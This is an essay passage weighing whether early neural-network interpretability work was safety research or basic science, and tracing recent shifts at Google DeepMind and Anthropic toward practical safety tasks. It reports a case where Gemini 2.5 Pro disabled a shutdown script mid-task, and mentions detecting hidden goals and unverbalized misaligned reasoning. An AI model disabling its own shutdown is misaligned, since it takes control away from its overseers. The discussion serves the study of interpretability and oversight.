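One way to make the dispute more concrete is to ask whether the researchers would have done the same work if nobody had ever worried about AI safety. The answer would show how much the concern changed the work, but not what anyone felt, because a person with two good reasons for doing something might have done it for either one alone.

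DeepDream would almost certainly have been the same without any concern for AI safety. Mordvintsev found the effect during time that Google allowed for side projects, and he later dismissed artificial general intelligence as a myth. Olah joined because the pictures excited him. Without him, the blog post might have read differently, but Mordvintsev's method would still have produced pictures of dogs in clouds.

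The 2017 article would probably have been much the same too. Its main technical contribution was a better way to represent the image during optimization, which anyone who wanted clearer pictures had reason to look for. Olah had been trying to understand networks since about 2012, and his employer had its own interest in knowing how they worked.

It is less certain that the article would have appeared in *Distill* without a safety motive. Hubinger reported that Olah wanted the journal to help change machine learning in a way that would also make AI safer. Without that hope, Olah might have put less effort into the journal, and the article might have appeared at a conference, with fewer interactive pictures and perhaps a year earlier or later. This is guesswork, since *Distill* also appealed to anyone who liked clear explanations.

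The circuits work, which began to appear in 2020, is the hardest case. Many of its findings have no special connection with safety. Olah told Wiblin about a "really beautiful" circuit that recognizes dogs' heads. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. Each suppresses the other, and the network then combines them to recognize a head facing in either direction. This finding would delight a curious researcher, but it is hard to think of an accident it would prevent.

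The choice of network also looks scientific. The team spent years studying an old image classifier, although someone concerned only with advanced AI might have gone straight to language models. Olah acknowledged that starting with small pieces of a network had a drawback, but he thought researchers needed a few cases they understood with certainty before they could trust conclusions about anything larger.

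Still, concern about safety may explain why Olah wanted the research to be so thorough. A biologist can make a discovery about a cell and leave most of it unexplained, but to say that a model will never deliberately do something, as Olah hoped to, researchers would have to rule out any rarely active feature that makes it behave differently. In his 2023 talk, he was "very worried" about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, because it could hide such features.

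Without the concern about safety, the individual experiments on circuits would probably have looked similar. But the auditing game might not have existed, and Olah might have been satisfied with explaining less of the network. OpenAI might also have been less willing to pay for a whole team, though a company could want one in order to build better models.

### What researchers did when safety came first

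Recent changes of direction at two AI companies come closer to a real comparison. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead choose problems that mattered for making artificial general intelligence go well, and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. One such test is to find a goal that somebody has deliberately hidden in a model.

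One investigation shows how different the resulting work can be. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment that would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that the shutdown came first, it always complied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that they stopped there because the simplest method had worked.

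Researchers studying shutdown found what they needed for safety without examining any neurons, and they stopped there. Someone who wanted to know how a neural network represents being shut down would have started at that point. Olah and his colleagues, by contrast, kept studying curve detectors until they could write the weights by hand.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that its advice depended on its goal. It wrote that a plan for how the work will help with advanced AI is probably less relevant for someone who wants to advance the scientific understanding of networks, but that testing ideas against objective tasks is still vital. It also recommended following curiosity for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the new insight made a difference.

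Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had mainly been trying, over the long term, to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of its reasoning. Lindsey listed "basic science of model cognition and generalization" as a separate part of the team's work.

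These changes in priorities show that understanding a network and reducing harm soon can call for different projects. But both teams already wanted to make AI safer, so they switched from a slower way of doing that to a faster one rather than from science to safety. Someone who thinks the slower way was more promising can still call the earlier work safety research.

The aims also remain mixed in practice. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team often explores a strange behaviour with whatever tools seem interesting until it understands the behaviour, and looks for a practical test only at the end. Most of the time, such a project might be hard to distinguish from basic science.

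*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replies to Google DeepMind with the story of Galileo's telescope. In 1609, Galileo showed the Venetian Senate that his instrument could reveal distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. David Bau, who studies the internals of language models, thinks interpretability researchers should likewise use their tools to ask what thinking is.

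A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to settle a dispute about whether the Earth moves round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the post. The example still works well for feature visualization, because Galileo used the same instrument for a military purpose and a scientific one. We can only usefully ask what he was doing with the telescope on a particular night, not whether it was "really" for ships or for planets.

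### What depends on the label

The label affects who gets credit. If DeepDream was safety research, the AI safety community can claim to have helped start the modern study of neural networks' internals. If it was basic science, that community adopted an idea from people who mostly had other interests, including Mordvintsev and the academic researchers before him. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports a related complaint from many academics who study language models, who accused mechanistic researchers of "rediscovering" methods their own field already used.

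Credit can also affect which ideas people trust. In a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability blamed the AI safety community's "genius worship culture", citing Olah as the example, and complained that the approach had dominated for years. Other readers disagreed strongly. But a reputation for having worked on safety since 2013 could make someone's research plans more persuasive to safety funders, whether or not the plans are good.

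Critics of the research have mostly asked whether it helps, which hardly depends on the early researchers' motives. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) that most proposed ways for interpretability to reduce AI risk were unconvincing, and that too many new safety researchers were choosing it. Stephen Casper, who had tested visualization tools on planted faults, wanted researchers to show that their methods were useful in practice. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team thanked him and several others for having made the team's points earlier.

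Casper was not calling for an end to the field, and in 2025 he co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues) with Neel Nanda, Jack Lindsey, David Bau and many others. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a more radical doubt, that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to be useful. Olah replied in 2023 that a task can be extremely hard without being impossible, and compared interpretability to reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. If the sceptics are right, money for safety should go elsewhere, but a funder of basic science might still pay for the attempt.

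Funders may also draw opposite lessons from the history, depending on how they classify the work. Suppose the early visualizations helped make today's audits possible. A safety funder who sees them as basic science might decide to support more curious people, because curiosity proved useful in ways nobody planned. A funder who sees them as safety research might credit foresight instead, and prefer applicants who can explain how their work will reduce harm.

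The comments on Google DeepMind's announcement contain much the same disagreement. One reader argued that nobody could have planned the most important breakthroughs around their later effects, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, more practical steps. A third worried that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

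The team agreed that undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries and that some researchers should do it. But they expected researchers to do too much of it, "because it's what many researchers find most appealing". Olah's career fits both sides of this argument. His curiosity led to ideas that safety researchers now use, but he would have found the work appealing even if it had produced nothing useful.

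Finally, the label changes how much safety research there seems to be. Anthropic's *Research* page describes its interpretability team as studying how language models work "as a foundation for AI safety". The page lists 35 posts from that team and 50 from the alignment team, so a count of safety posts from these two teams could be 50 or as many as 85, depending on whether it includes interpretability.

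Counts of people have the same problem. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and it names the philosopher David Chalmers among its examples. Arb Research, which produced the review with money from a major funder of AI safety, warns that the review mostly captures work that is easy to recognize and could already appear in a paper. A similar review in 2015 would have left out anyone who studied neural networks because of a private worry about AI.

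The choice matters even more in a small field. Three people signed Google's first post about DeepDream. A historian counting the safety researchers at Google that summer could include all three because of what their method later led to, only Olah because he may already have been concerned about safety, or none because the post did not mention safety.
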